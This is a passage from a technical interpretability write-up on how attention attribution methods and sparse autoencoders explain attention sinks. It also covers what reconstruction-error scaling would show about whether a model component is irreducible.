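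Because the normalization divisor is fixed, the graph also can't show how a massive activation shrinks the other entries of its token's vector. It would leave out most of the nullspace pair's effect on entropy too, since that effect largely depends on the divisor changing.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. They write the vectors of the attending token and the attended token as sums of SAE features, a bias and an error. The logit between the two tokens is, apart from scaling,

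s = (Σ query features + bias + error)ᵀ W (Σ key features + bias + error)

where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each pair of components, and the terms add up to s.

The researchers tested this on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The earlier graph showed only that the model copied "Sally" from the first mention. The new method showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key side, the model named other aunts instead.

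Some terms combine the constant bias on the query side with a feature on the key side, which makes a head favor certain tokens whatever the query. For example, in a multiple-choice question, some heads generally tended to attend to correct answers. For a sink, the key is nearly constant, so most of the variation in its logit should come from the query.

However, this method explains logits but not the competition between them. In the earlier softmax example, a matching token nearly halved the sink's share without changing the sink's logit. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot automatically identify such effects. If the SAE was also trained without spike tokens, the sink's key would probably end up mostly in the error term.

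*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) includes the competition between tokens for attention in its attributions. It applies them to sentences where the model must identify who receives something, and finds that the circuit changes with the structure of the prompt. The same approach could show which tokens draw attention away from a sink.

### What would count as evidence of irreducibility

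Since a dense signal can lie along a single line, better evidence would be how reconstruction error falls as an SAE gets more latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among the features in the data:

minimize Σ p(i) L(i, n(i)), subject to Σ n(i) = N

Here p(i) is how often feature i occurs, n(i) is the number of latents it gets, and L(i, n) is the error that remains with n latents. The formula assumes that features occupy separate, perpendicular subspaces, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. A dense feature has a large p(i), so under this formula it should get latents early, even in a small dictionary.

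The shape of a feature determines how fast reconstruction error falls as latents are added. For a signal along a line, two latents bring the error to zero. If a signal moves around a circle and only one latent can be active at a time, an SAE with 4 evenly spaced directions leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained, one with 8 leaves 5%, and one with 16 leaves 1.3%. If two latents can be active together, 4 directions are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. A slow fall in error may therefore mean only that the sparsity rule doesn't suit the signal's shape.

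The test also needs texts that the SAE was not trained on. Dorrell shows that a sufficiently wide dictionary has an optimal solution with a separate latent for each training example, so even random noise would appear decomposable on the training data.

If a component is irreducible in the sense defined at the start, the error on new texts would therefore level off well above zero, however large the dictionary and however many latents can be active. None of these studies shows such a plateau. The dense-latent study shows that certain subspaces produce dense latents and that some of their directions affect the output, but not that any of these subspaces is irreducible. An opposed pair with no known meaning is still a single known direction. The content error that Delisle and Tan measured is a better candidate, because it remains after PC1 is removed and replacing the real activations with the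 SAE's output still raises the model's loss. But in GPT-2 this error still fell when they doubled the dictionary size or the number of active latents. They also cite earlier work in which a linear formula could predict much of an SAE's error from the activation, so even the part that SAEs miss has some simple structure.
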